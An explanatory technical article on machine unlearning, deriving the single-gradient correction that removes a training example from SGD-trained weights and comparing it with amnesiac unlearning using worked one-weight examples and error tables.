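# Unrolling SGD: removing training examples by adding their gradients back into the final weights

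## What it means to remove an example from a trained model

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained machine-learning model so that it resembles one trained without certain examples. The examples to be removed are called the forget set, and the rest are the retain set. The obvious method is to train a new model on the retain set alone. This takes a lot of computation for a large neural network, so researchers have looked for ways to correct the existing model instead. *Unrolling SGD* (Thudi, Deza and colleagues, 2021) proposed one of the methods that require the least computation. Training builds a model's weights through a long series of small steps, so one can estimate what an example contributed to those steps and subtract it from the final weights.

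### How an example gets into the weights

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, which together form a vector $w$. Training adjusts the weights to make the function's outputs fit a set of examples, such as labeled photographs. The loss, $\ell(x; w)$, measures how badly the model with weights $w$ does on example $x$. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. This loss is about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

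The gradient, $\nabla \ell(x; w)$, is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small move the opposite way lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, makes such moves over and over. At each step it takes a handful of examples, called a mini-batch, averages their gradients and moves the weights against the average:

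$$w_{i+1} = w_i - \frac{\eta}{b} \sum_{x \in B_i} \nabla \ell(x; w_i)$$

Here $B_i$ is the mini-batch at step $i$, $b$ is the number of examples in it, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. Training usually runs for several epochs, or full passes through the training set, so each example contributes several gradients, each computed at different weights. In the image experiments of Thudi and colleagues, five epochs came to 7,812 steps.

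Writing the updates one after another, from the starting weights $w_0$ to the final weights $w_t$, gives a single sum:

$$w_t = w_0 - \frac{\eta}{b} \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \sum_{x \in B_i} \nabla \ell(x; w_i)$$

A developer who ships the model ships its final weights, $w_t$. Deleting a photograph from the training set afterwards does not change $w_t$, because the photograph's gradients are already in the sum. Nor can the developer remove the photograph by erasing particular weights, because its gradient can affect every weight in the network, and the gradients of all the other examples affect the same weights.

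How much one example matters varies a lot. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) use a score from the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman, which is the probability that a model predicts an example's given label when the example was in the training set, minus the probability when it was not. An ordinary photograph of a cat should score near zero, since the other cats in the data teach the model enough. A photograph of a cat labelled "chair" scores high, because a model would give that answer only if it had trained on that photograph. Researchers call high-scoring examples memorised.

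### Why anyone wants an example out

The most common reason to remove an example from a trained model is legal. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and according to the European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), it is one of the data rights that people exercise most often. It is less clear how far the right applies to a model that already exists. In a review of the field, Zhang, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) read Article 17 as requiring the operator to delete the record and retrain. AI developers have resisted that reading, mainly arguing that retraining would be impractical or technically infeasible and that filtering a model's output should be enough, in responses summarised in the UK Information Commissioner's Office's *Engineering individual rights into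 generative AI models*.

A filter doesn't change the weights, so someone who gets around it may still be able to extract the example. In October, Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, reported that the ICO had told developers of large models to enable people to exercise their rights. The regulator also pointed to growing evidence that outsiders can extract training data from models, and said that this data may include email signatures, passwords and API keys (the codes that give a program access to a service). A memorised password is a problem even if nobody has filed a request to remove it.

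Data may also need to be removed because it should never have been included. An attacker can add crafted examples to a training set to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues list this among the reasons to remove data after training. Mistakes in the data can also harm a model. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, looked for training examples whose absence would make a model more accurate, and improved image classifiers by removing the examples their method identified. Their problem was harder in one respect than an erasure request, because they had to find the harmful examples themselves.

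The attacker's case also shows a limit of removing specific examples. If the developer has found only half of the poisoned examples, removing their influence may well leave the backdoor in place, because the model was also trained on the other half. Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling the removal of specific examples' effects "untraining" and the removal of the whole behaviour they represent "unlearning". Most of the literature calls both unlearning. Adding gradients back to the weights is a form of untraining, and the definitions below are definitions of untraining.

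### Exact and approximate unlearning

Cao and Yang introduced the term "machine unlearning" in 2015. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) credits them with the demanding goal that is still central to the field, which is to produce a model whose outputs follow the same distribution as those of a model trained from scratch without the deleted data. The goal compares distributions because the starting weights and the order of the examples are usually random, so two training runs on the same data give different models.

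Write $A(D)$ for the model that training produces from a dataset $D$, $F$ for the forget set, and $U$ for the unlearning procedure. Under the definition in *Learning to Unlearn* (2026), $U$ achieves exact unlearning if and only if

$$\mathcal{P}\big(U(D, F, A(D))\big) = \mathcal{P}\big(A(D \setminus F)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ stands for the distribution over models and $D \setminus F$ is the retain set. Every possible model has to be as likely to come out of the unlearning procedure as out of retraining.

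Approximate unlearning asks only that the two distributions be close. A common version, which Triantafillou and colleagues take from earlier work, borrows its form from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation may reveal about any one record. For every set $R$ of possible weights,

$$\Pr[\text{retrained} \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\text{unlearned} \in R] + \delta$$

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. Setting $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to zero gives exact unlearning back. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no outcome can be more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other, and someone handed a single model would have little to go on in guessing which procedure made it. This is one way among several to define closeness. *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely people use the term "unlearning" for language models, allows distances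 between weights or between outputs, provided that the yardstick is explicit and the comparison is with a model retrained on the retain set. By that standard an output filter is not unlearning at all, however useful it may be.

Retraining is the standard because it meets the exact definition automatically. It is also easy to defend to an outsider, because the removed example was never in the new model's training set and so cannot have influenced it. Retraining also settles how the model should treat the removed example afterwards. A retrained model will often still classify a deleted cat photograph correctly, because it has learned about cats from other photographs. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a properly unlearned model should then classify it correctly too. A procedure that changes the model until it gets the example wrong has gone too far.

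Exact removal by retraining takes a full training run for each request, or for each batch of requests. Zhang and colleagues describe a scheme that reduces this computation. The developer splits the data into blocks, trains a separate sub-model on each block and combines their outputs, so that a deletion means retraining only one sub-model. That still counts as exact, but the developer must have built the model this way from the start. Studying deletion takes many more runs. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, measured the effect of leaving out each of 50 examples in turn, and repeated this with 50 random seeds to average out chance. That took 2,550 training runs, which was feasible because the model was the smallest version of GPT-2 and the training set held only 1,024 short sequences of text.

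### Which retrained model is the target

Because training involves randomness, "the model retrained without the example" has two reasonable interpretations.

One reading takes the whole distribution of possible final weights as the target. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes training as drawing a sample from this distribution, which depends on the dataset. Removing an example changes the distribution, and successful unlearning turns a draw from the old one into a draw from the new one. Both definitions above rely on this reading. It also fits the purpose of an erasure request, since any draw from the new distribution would satisfy the person who makes the request, whichever random seed the company used.

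The other reading fixes the randomness. Hara and colleagues define what they call counterfactual SGD: start from the same initial weights, go through the same mini-batches in the same order, and simply skip the removed example $x^*$ wherever it comes up. With a prime to mark the weights of this alternative run,

$$w'_{i+1} = w'_i - \frac{\eta}{b} \sum_{x \in B_i,\; x \neq x^*} \nabla \ell(x; w'_i), \qquad w'_0 = w_0$$

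The divisor $b$ stays the same even in a mini-batch that has lost an example. An ordinary retraining script would not produce this model, because it would reshuffle the data and fill the gap. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) splits the error of any prediction about retraining into a part that a better method could reduce and an irreducible part that comes from the randomness of training. Fixing the starting weights and the data order makes the second part zero, so the question has a definite answer, which is the model this particular run would have produced without the example, rather than an average over possible new models.

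The difference matters in practice for a method that edits weights. If the comparison model came from a different random start, most of the distance between the two sets of weights would come from the seeds, which would hide the effect of one photograph among tens of thousands. For the same reason, the 2,550 runs for *LoRIF* share starting weights and mini-batches within each seed, whether they use the full data or leave out an example.

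Success on the second target is evidence about the first, though it falls well short of the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee above. Thudi and colleagues pair every possible order of the training data with a copy that has $x^*$ struck out in place. They show that if a correction lands close, on average, to the right weights for each order, the distribution of corrected weights is close to the distribution from retraining. The proof covers a fixed set of starting weights, mini-batches of a single example, and corrections that depend only on those starting weights and the order of the data. It also makes assumptions about the small numerical noise in training.

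### Verification error

With a single target model, it becomes possible to say how far off a correction is. Let $w'$ be the weights of the retrained model, in the sense of the same start and the same order with the example skipped, and let $w''$ be the weights of the unlearned model. The verification error is the Euclidean distance between them:

$$v = \lVert w'' - w' \rVert_2$$

A value of zero means that the correction has reproduced the retrained model weight for weight. The uncorrected model, left as it was after the deletion request, has a distance from $w'$ too, and a correction is worth making only if it brings that distance down. (Rounding differences on real hardware mean that even two identical runs can end at slightly different weights, so a measured $v$ carries some noise.)

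Thudi and colleagues acknowledge that computing the verification error $v$ requires $w'$, which comes from the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. Anyone who has $w'$ can deploy it without needing the correction. Verification error is therefore a research tool: researchers can retrain a modest model to learn how far to trust an approximate method on models that nobody will retrain. A company answering a deletion request needs a different measure that it can calculate from the training run it already has.

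### Taking the steps back

The final weights are the starting weights minus a sum of scaled gradients, some of which were computed on $x^*$. The shortcut is to add those terms back. This takes one gradient calculation for each time the example came up in training, or fewer with further approximation, whereas a training run takes many thousands.

The result is inexact because the other entries on the list also depend on $x^*$. We can see this in a model with one weight. Its loss is half the squared distance between the weight $w$ and a data point $x$, so the gradient is $w - x$. Training starts at $w_0 = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.1 and mini-batches of one. The first example, which we will remove later, is $x^* = 4$. Its gradient is $-4$, and the weight moves to 0.4. The second example is 2. Its gradient at 0.4 is $-1.6$, and the weight moves to 0.56, where training ends.

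If training skips the first example, the weight is still 0 when the second example is used. The gradient there is $-2$, so the retrained model ends with a weight of 0.2. The shortcut instead takes the finished weight, 0.56, and reverses the first step of 0.4, which gives 0.16. Its verification error is 0.04, against 0.36 for the uncorrected model. The correction removes most of the example's effect but goes slightly too far. The first example had brought the weight closer to 2, so the second example moved it by 0.16 instead of 0.2, and reversing the first step doesn't correct that difference.

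In a real network, thousands of steps follow the first appearance of $x^*$, and SGD computes all their gradients at weights that $x^*$ has already changed. Each altered gradient changes the weights again, which alters the next gradient. The differences in the weights may shrink as training goes on, as they would in the one-weight model, or they may grow. Recomputing all those gradients at the weights SGD would have reached without $x^*$ would remove the error completely, but that is the same as retraining.

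## Deriving the correction from the training steps

Thudi and colleagues rewrite the sum of training steps with every gradient computed at the starting weights. An example's contribution then splits into a part that takes one gradient to compute and a part that can take thousands of calculations. Their method, single gradient unlearning, removes the first part and leaves the second in the model.

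### The first three steps

Write $L_i(w)$ for the average loss on mini-batch $B_i$, and $g_i$ for the gradient of $L_i$ at the starting weights $w_0$. SGD takes its first step from $w_0$, so that step needs no approximation:

$$w_1 = w_0 - \eta g_0$$

The second step uses the gradient at $w_1$:

$$w_2 = w_0 - \eta g_0 - \eta \nabla L_1(w_0 - \eta g_0)$$

This is still exact, but $g_0$ now sits inside the gradient of the second batch.

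A Taylor expansion moves $g_0$ out into a term of its own. It estimates a function near some point from the function's value and slope at that point. The function here is a gradient, and its slope is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. With $H_i$ for the Hessian of $L_i$ at $w_0$, the first-order expansion is

$$\nabla L_1(w_1) \approx g_1 + H_1 (w_1 - w_0) = g_1 - \eta H_1 g_0$$

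Putting this into the second step gives

$$w_2 \approx w_0 - \eta (g_0 + g_1) + \eta^2 H_1 g_0$$

The last term, $\eta^2 H_1 g_0$, is the change in the second batch's step caused by the first batch. If the first step also lowers the second batch's loss, the second step is shorter than it would have been from $w_0$.

The third step works the same way, with the estimated displacement $w_2 - w_0$ in place of $w_1 - w_0$:

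$$w_3 \approx w_0 - \eta (g_0 + g_1 + g_2) + \eta^2 \big[ H_1 g_0 + H_2 (g_0 + g_1) \big] - \eta^3 H_2 H_1 g_0$$

The $\eta^3$ term is an effect at two removes: the first batch changed the second step, and this change altered the third.

### The general form

After $t$ steps the pattern is

$$w_t \approx w_0 - \eta \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} g_i + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} f(i)$$

$$f(i) = -\eta H_i \Big( -\eta \sum_{j=0}^{i-1} g_j + \sum_{j=0}^{i-1} f(j) \Big), \qquad f(0) = 0$$

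The bracket in $f(i)$ is the estimated displacement of the weights by the start of step $i$. Multiplying it by $H_i$ gives the resulting change in that step's gradient, and multiplying again by $-\eta$ gives the change in the weight update. The definition is recursive because the displacement at step $i$ includes all the earlier values of $f$.

Thudi and colleagues call the two sums the first and the second. The names "gradient sum", for the sum of the $g_i$, and "curvature sum", for the sum of the $f(i)$, are easier to tell apart.

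The order of the batches does not affect the gradient sum, because every gradient in it is evaluated at $w_0$, regardless of when the batch was used. The curvature sum does depend on order, since $f(i)$ involves only the batches that came before step $i$. In the three-step formula, $H_2$ multiplies both $g_0$ and $g_1$, while $H_0$ does not appear because no batch came before the first.

### Single gradient unlearning

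Suppose training runs for $m$ epochs. The example $x^*$ comes up once in each, as one of $b$ examples in a mini-batch, so the gradient sum contains $m$ identical copies of $\nabla \ell(x^*; w_0)/b$. Together they moved the weights by $-\frac{\eta m}{b} \nabla \ell(x^*; w_0)$. Adding the same amount back gives the rule:

$$w'' = w_t + \frac{\eta m}{b} \nabla \ell(x^*; w_0)$$

The run of 7,812 steps over five epochs used batches of 32 images. With a learning rate of 0.01, the factor multiplying the gradient would be about 0.0016. The correction needs the starting weights, the example and one gradient calculation, so it takes the same amount of work however long training lasted.

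The weights $w_t$ in the rule are the real final weights, which the developer already has. Only the estimate of how much of $w_t$ is due to $x^*$ is approximate. Evaluating the gradient at $w_0$ also keeps the method within the conditions of Thudi and colleagues' proof about distributions of weights.

### Why the curvature sum stays in

The example also appears in the curvature sum, both in the gradients and in the Hessians. The largest part of that sum, Thudi and colleagues argue, is the part that contains $\eta^2$:

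$$\eta^2 \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} H_i \sum_{j=0}^{i-1} g_j$$

(The paper prints $t-1$ as the upper limit of the inner sum, but only gradients from before step $i$ belong there.) Every term is a Hessian multiplied by a vector. Software can compute this product without writing out the Hessian, which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million weights, but computing it still takes at least as much work as computing a gradient.

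Let $i^*$ be the step at which $x^*$ first comes up. The Hessian of that step's batch multiplies $i^*$ earlier gradients, giving $i^*$ products. Each of the $t - 1 - i^*$ later steps adds one product, in which that step's Hessian multiplies the gradient of the batch containing $x^*$. That makes $t - 1$ products involving $x^*$, which is an undercount because $x^*$ comes up again in later epochs. Training computes $b$ gradients at each of $t$ steps, so if every product involves just one example, removing $x^*$ from the $\eta^2$ part takes about $1/b$ of the work of training. For the five-epoch run, that is 7,811 products against roughly 250,000 gradients, or 3%. Thudi and colleagues consider this too much for a method whose appeal is that it needs a single gradient.

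The $1/b$ figure is too low for the steps after $i^*$, where the Hessian is taken over the whole batch and the product therefore involves all $b$ examples. If $x^*$ comes up early, nearly all the terms come from these steps, and the count approaches that of full training.

It is too high in another respect, because all the Hessians are taken at the same point, $w_0$, so a training example contributes the same Hessian in every epoch. One can multiply that Hessian by the gradient of $x^*$ once and weight the result by the number of times $x^*$ had already come up, so one pass over the data replaces $m$ passes. The terms in which the Hessian of $x^*$ multiplies earlier gradients take one more pass, of ordinary gradients. For a model trained for 50 epochs, this is a modest fraction of the computation needed for retraining, so computation alone is a weak reason to leave the $\eta^2$ part in. A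 stronger reason is that removing it can make the correction worse, as happens in a model small enough to work out by hand.

### A worked example

The one-weight model from earlier has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w - c)^2$ for a data point $c$, so its Hessian is 1 everywhere. Training again starts at 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, but now takes one step on each of three data points, in the order 4, 1, 2. The example to remove is the 4.

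The weight moves from 0 to 0.4, then to 0.46, and training ends at 0.614. When the model is retrained without the 4, the weight moves from 0 to 0.1 and ends at 0.29. The gradient of the removed example at the starting weight is $-4$, so the rule adds $0.1 \times (-4) = -0.4$ to the final weight and gives 0.214. The corrected model's verification error is 0.076, compared with 0.324 for the uncorrected model.

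The Taylor expansion is exact for quadratic losses like this one, because their gradients are linear in the weight and have no higher derivatives. The three gradients at 0 are $-4$, $-1$ and $-2$, and they contribute 0.7 to the final weight. The curvature sum consists of $f(1) = -0.04$ and $f(2) = -0.046$. Adding these to 0.7 gives 0.614, the true final weight. In the retrained model, the gradient sum contributes 0.3 and the curvature sum contributes $-0.01$.

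All of the 0.076 therefore comes from dropping the curvature sum, which is $-0.086$ in the original run and $-0.01$ in the retrained one. As in the earlier two-step run, the correction does not account for how the removed example shortened the later steps.

### Over-correction

Each further training step moves the weight a tenth of the way towards the current data point. If two copies of the model are trained on the same data point, the gap between them shrinks by a tenth. The original and retrained models are two such copies, so after $k$ later steps the removed example's remaining effect is $0.4 \times 0.9^k$, whatever the later data points are. The correction removes 0.4 regardless of $k$. In a network, a matrix built from the Hessian takes the place of the 0.9.

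| Steps after the removed example | Error of the uncorrected model | Error after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.324 | 0.076 |
| 6 | 0.213 | 0.187 |
| 7 | 0.191 | 0.209 |
| 20 | 0.049 | 0.351 |
| 50 | 0.002 | 0.398 |

The correction helps if at most six training steps follow the example. After seven or more, less than half of the original 0.4 remains in the weight, so removing all 0.4 moves the model further from the retrained one. After 50 steps, almost none of the example's effect remains, and the uncorrected model is about 200 times closer to the retrained model than the corrected one is.

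The rule is still inaccurate when training repeats the example. Suppose training goes through 4, 1 and 2 several times in the same order. After three epochs, the uncorrected model is 0.67 from the retrained one and the corrected model is 0.53 from it. After four epochs, the distances are 0.76 and 0.84, so the correction now does harm. The rule uses the example's starting gradient of $-4$ for every epoch, but by the fourth epoch the weight has reached 1.39 and the example's gradient is $-2.6$. Similarly, as a classifier learns to label an example correctly, the loss on that example falls and its gradient usually shrinks too, so the gradient at $w_0$ overstates what the example contributed later.

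### Is a small learning rate enough?

Thudi and colleagues concentrate on the $\eta^2$ part because $\eta$ is usually 0.1 or less, which makes $\eta^3$ and higher powers much smaller. This reasoning is incomplete because the powers of $\eta$ don't all come with the same number of terms, and the number grows with the length of training.

In the one-weight model the whole series is easy to write down. With two later steps, the removed example's effect on the final weight is

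$$0.4 - 0.08 + 0.004 = 0.324$$

where successive terms contain $\eta$, $\eta^2$ and $\eta^3$. The terms do shrink quickly. A correction that took the $\eta^2$ term into account as well would have an error of only 0.004. With 50 later steps and the same learning rate, the series begins

$$0.4 - 2.0 + 4.9 - 7.84 + 9.21 - 8.48 + \dots$$

and the full sum is 0.002. The $\eta^2$ term is five times as large as the $\eta$ term, and the $\eta^3$ term is larger again. Including the $\eta^2$ term and stopping there would put the example's effect at $-1.6$, and the "improved" correction would end up 1.6 away from the retrained model, four times as far as the simple one.

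The ratio of the second term to the first is $0.1 \times 50$, or in general the learning rate times the curvature times the number of later steps. This product has to be small. With learning rate $\eta$ and curvature $h$, $k$ later steps multiply the example's effect by $(1 - \eta h)^k$, and the correction helps while that factor is above one half. For small $\eta h$, this requires $\eta h k$ to stay below about 0.69. Halving the learning rate and training for twice as many steps doesn't change the product.

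Counting terms for a full training run leads to the same conclusion. The $\eta^2$ part of the curvature sum has $t(t-1)/2$ products, and the $\eta^3$ part has $t(t-1)(t-2)/6$, which is about 2,600 times as many for 7,812 steps. This ratio is a worst case, because products that point in different directions partly cancel. Still, $\eta$ times the curvature would have to be below about 0.0004 to guarantee that the $\eta^3$ part is smaller.

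### Other kinds of loss

The one-weight loss is strongly convex, meaning its curvature never falls below some positive value. Gradient descent on such a loss brings runs from different starting points closer together, so the removed example's influence fades. Mu and Klabjan (2025), in *Descend or Rewind?*, worked out how far this holds for other losses. They compared training on the full dataset with training on the retain set, let the two runs share as many random choices as possible, and bounded the expected distance between the resulting weights.

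For strongly convex losses, the bound levels off as training continues. For other convex losses, which may have flat stretches but never curve downwards, it grows in proportion to the number of steps. For non-convex losses, it grows exponentially.

The single-gradient correction adds one copy of the gradient per epoch, so it grows in proportion to the number of epochs. The bound grows at that rate only when the loss is convex but not strongly convex. On a strongly convex loss, long training makes the correction too large. On a nonconvex loss, such as a neural network's, it may be much too small. If the curvature in the one-weight model were $-1$ at every step after the first, the example's effect would grow by a tenth each time, from 0.4 to about 47 after 50 steps, and the correction would still remove only 0.4. Mu and Klabjan's bounds are upper limits, so actual runs may drift apart more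 slowly.

A network's loss is nearly flat in some directions and curves up or down in others. If every batch had the same fixed Hessian, training along each of its eigenvectors (directions in which the Hessian only scales a vector) would behave like training a separate one-weight model, with the matching eigenvalue as its curvature. The correction would be nearly exact in flat directions, too large where the loss curves up and too small where it curves down. Whether it helps overall would depend on how the example's gradient is spread over these directions.

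### How curved the path is

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) trained a network with plain SGD on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a default learning rate of 0.01. At that rate, steps on a quadratic loss overshoot by more and more once the curvature exceeds $2/\eta = 200$. In a direction with a hundredth of that curvature, $\eta h$ is 0.02 per step, and the correction stops helping after 34 later steps. For it to help after 7,812 steps, the curvature would have to be below about 0.009. Many directions may be that flat, since most studies of the Hessian find a few large eigenvalues and many much smaller ones. In the few steep directions, the correction will not help after that many steps.

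All of this assumes constant curvature, as does the derivation, which uses the Hessian at $w_0$ for every step. In real training the curvature changes a great deal. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained a VGG, a type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with steps small enough to approximate continuous descent. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose from 6.3 at the start to a peak of 2,227.6, so an expansion around the starting weights would underestimate the peak curvature by a factor of about 350.

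Cohen and colleagues found that, with steps of ordinary size and the whole dataset in every batch, the largest eigenvalue rises to about $2/\eta$ and then stays there. A quadratic approximation predicts that training diverges at that level, but the actual loss keeps falling, though unevenly. For SGD with small batches, they report that the eigenvalue does not always settle at a fixed value, and that large learning rates and small batches keep it lower. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) describes the eigenvalue's typical course under both methods as a short dip followed by a sustained increase.

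Constant curvature is a more plausible assumption for wide networks, shallow networks and easy tasks, where curvature rises less, according to Cohen and colleagues. The derivation also allows $w_0$ to be an already trained model. Brief fine-tuning from such a model suits the method better than a long run from random weights, because it takes fewer steps and often follows a shorter path.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, in effect tested the expansion directly, though they were not studying unlearning. They took saved weights from language models of 43 million to 787 million parameters, froze each batch's gradient and Hessian at those weights, and continued running the training algorithm on the resulting quadratic losses. The recursion for $f(i)$ describes the same procedure, with $w_0$ as the point of expansion and plain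 SGD as the algorithm.

The quadratic approximation diverged at every learning rate, while the real training runs stayed stable. The cause was negative curvature, which was slight, usually less than a tenth of the largest positive curvature. But any negative curvature eventually makes a quadratic model diverge, and a lower learning rate only delays this. Cai and colleagues then added just enough positive curvature to cancel the negative curvature. In one run, the adjusted approximation stayed bounded at the actual learning rate and diverged when they raised the rate by 20%. With small batches, or after a large enough cut in the learning rate, it stayed bounded by a wider margin.

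These runs used AdamW, which is more elaborate than SGD, and staying bounded is a much weaker property than being accurate. Even so, the result is evidence against treating the curvature sum as a small remainder in a long training run, and against expecting more terms of the expansion around $w_0$ to fix the correction. In the real network, the changing curvature keeps the weights from diverging, and an expansion with a frozen Hessian leaves out that change.

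### Conditions on the training run

The other assumptions concern the training procedure. Some are easy to relax in the gradient sum, but doing so requires keeping more records.

- The learning rate is constant. Most training schedules change it over time. The factor $\eta m$ then has to become the sum of the learning rates at the steps where $x^*$ came up, so the developer needs to know which steps those were.
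- There is no momentum. Momentum adds a decaying share of earlier gradients to each step, so a single gradient keeps moving the weights for many steps. In the form that most software uses for SGD, with the common setting of 0.9, a gradient eventually moves the weights ten times as far as it would in plain SGD. The unmodified rule would add back a tenth of that.
- The algorithm is not Adam or a relative of it. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. The removed example helped to set this estimate, so it also changed the scale of steps that used other examples. Cai and colleagues deal with the divisor in their approximation by freezing it along with the Hessian, which is one more thing that real training does not do.
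- There is no data augmentation. Image classifiers often train on randomly cropped or flipped versions of each photograph. The gradient sum then contains gradients of $m$ different pictures in place of $m$ copies of one gradient, and adding back the original's gradient $m$ times is only roughly right.
- The other examples keep their places, as in the fixed-order retraining behind the verification error. Reshuffling the data would leave the gradient sum alone but change the curvature sum.
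- Each example has a gradient of its own. Batch normalisation, a common component of image classifiers, rescales a network's internal values using averages over the mini-batch. An example's gradient then depends on which other examples shared its batch, and its share of the step is no longer a separate term that one can add back.

Thudi and colleagues trained their models without a learning-rate schedule, augmentation, momentum or Adam. The code they started from reaches 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, but the same network reached about 77% under these restrictions. The restrictions reduced accuracy much less in fine-tuning. DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on general text, still classified about 92% of film reviews correctly.

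## Choosing which gradients to add back and what to record during training

Single gradient unlearning takes the removed example's gradient at the starting weights. SGD used that gradient only if the example was in the very first mini-batch. Suppose $x^*$ came up once in each of $m$ epochs, at steps $i_1, \dots, i_m$. Its direct contribution to the final weights, leaving aside its effect on other examples' gradients, was then

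$$-\frac{\eta}{b} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla \ell(x^*; w_{i_k})$$

Each set of weights $w_{i_k}$ existed for one step before SGD overwrote it. To reverse this sum, a developer needs either information recorded during training or a gradient computed at weights that still exist.

### Three versions of the correction

The starting-weight version is the rule from the derivation:

$$w'' = w_t + \frac{\eta m}{b} \nabla \ell(x^*; w_0)$$

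The developer can save the starting weights or regenerate them from the random seed.

The recorded version reverses the updates that SGD actually made. With $\Delta_i = w_{i+1} - w_i$ for the change in the weights at step $i$,

$$w'' = w_t - \sum_{i \,:\, x^* \in B_i} \Delta_i$$

Subtracting the $m$ updates that included the example requires no gradient calculation, but the developer must have saved those updates during training. With mini-batches of one, this exactly reverses the example's direct contribution to the weights. In larger batches, each update also contains the gradients of other examples.

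The final-weight version uses the weights the developer already has:

$$w'' = w_t + \frac{\eta m}{b} \nabla \ell(x^*; w_t)$$

It needs one gradient calculation and no records beyond the training settings. SGD never used this gradient, since training stopped on reaching $w_t$.

A linear classifier shows how the three differ. Take two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$ and the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-q})$, where the margin $q = y\, w \cdot x$ measures how firmly the classifier gives the right answer. The gradient on $x^*$ is $-y x^* / (1 + e^{q})$, so its direction stays fixed and only its length changes. If training starts from zero weights and ends with a margin of 4, the fraction $1/(1+e^q)$ falls from 0.5 to 0.018. The starting-weight version uses 0.5 for every epoch and the final-weight version uses 0.018, while the true contributions fall from the first value towards the second. In a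 deep network, the direction of the gradient changes as well.

All three versions ignore how $x^*$ changed the later steps, so the one that computes the direct contribution correctly does not always give the best result. The table shows this by listing distances from the retrained model for the one-weight example in the previous section, where the model is trained on 4, 1 and 2 and the 4 is to be removed.

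| Epochs | Uncorrected | Starting-weight gradient | Recorded updates | Final-weight gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 3.17 | 1.71 | 1.00 |

After three epochs, the 4 had contributed 1.03 directly, but later steps had reduced its effect to 0.67. Subtracting the recorded updates removes the full 1.03. The final-weight gradient is smaller because the weight has moved towards 4, so using it removes 0.78. All three versions remove too much on this loss, and the final-weight gradient comes closest because it underestimates the direct contribution. After ten epochs, all three make the result worse.

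### Amnesiac unlearning

*Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) introduced the version that uses updates recorded during training, under the name amnesiac unlearning. During training, the model's owner logs which examples were in each batch and saves the change in the weights after every batch. When asked to delete an example, the owner finds the batches that contained it and subtracts their updates from the final weights. An owner who knows in advance which examples may need to be deleted can save only the updates from batches that contain them.

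Saving updates during training has some practical advantages over calculating a gradient later. A saved update already reflects the learning rate at that step and any random cropping of the picture, so the owner doesn't have to reconstruct them. The owner also doesn't need a copy of the example, only a record of which batches contained it. Momentum is still a problem because it carries part of the example's gradient into the updates of later batches, and those updates stay in the model.

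Graves and colleagues warn that undoing a batch does not give the same weights as retraining without it. If a model trains on three batches and the owner undoes the second, the weights still include the third batch's update, which SGD computed after the second batch had changed the weights. If the one-weight model trains on the batches 4, 1 and 2, undoing the 1 gives a weight of 0.554, whereas training on only 4 and 2 gives 0.56.

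In practice, the other examples in each batch are a bigger problem. With batches of 32, removing one photograph after five epochs means subtracting five updates, which contain five gradients of that photograph and 155 gradients of photographs that should stay. If all the gradients in a batch have the same length, the other 31 add up to a vector about 5.6 times as long as the photograph's gradient when their directions are unrelated, and 31 times as long when they all point the same way. Unless later training has greatly amplified the photograph's effect, the subtraction can easily leave the weights further from the retrained model than before.

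### What the experiments found

Graves and colleagues tested the method with ResNet-18 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). On CIFAR-100, they ran a membership inference attack on a set of training images, using 16 models of their own to train the attack to identify training data. They reported that the attack's recall, the share of those images it identified as training data, fell from 0.97 before the subtraction to 0 immediately after it, with no further training.

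In an experiment on MNIST, researchers removed the digit 3 and tried to reconstruct it from the weights. The pictures were dark and jumbled but still suggested the shape of a 3. After five to ten epochs of training on the other digits, the shape was almost unrecognisable. They concluded that the method suits a small number of examples better than a whole class.

The recall result is weaker evidence than it looks because Graves and colleagues did not attack a model trained from scratch without the removed images. Their "naive retraining" baseline continues from the trained weights without those images, and the attack's recall on it fell to 0.09 after one epoch and 0 after three. An attack usually mistakes some unseen images for training data, so the right value for recall may well be above zero.

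Removing up to 1% of the batches left accuracy close to its original level, but accuracy dropped quickly beyond that. In the CIFAR-100 test, removing about 6% of the batches lowered accuracy on the other data, and a short period of fine-tuning restored it.

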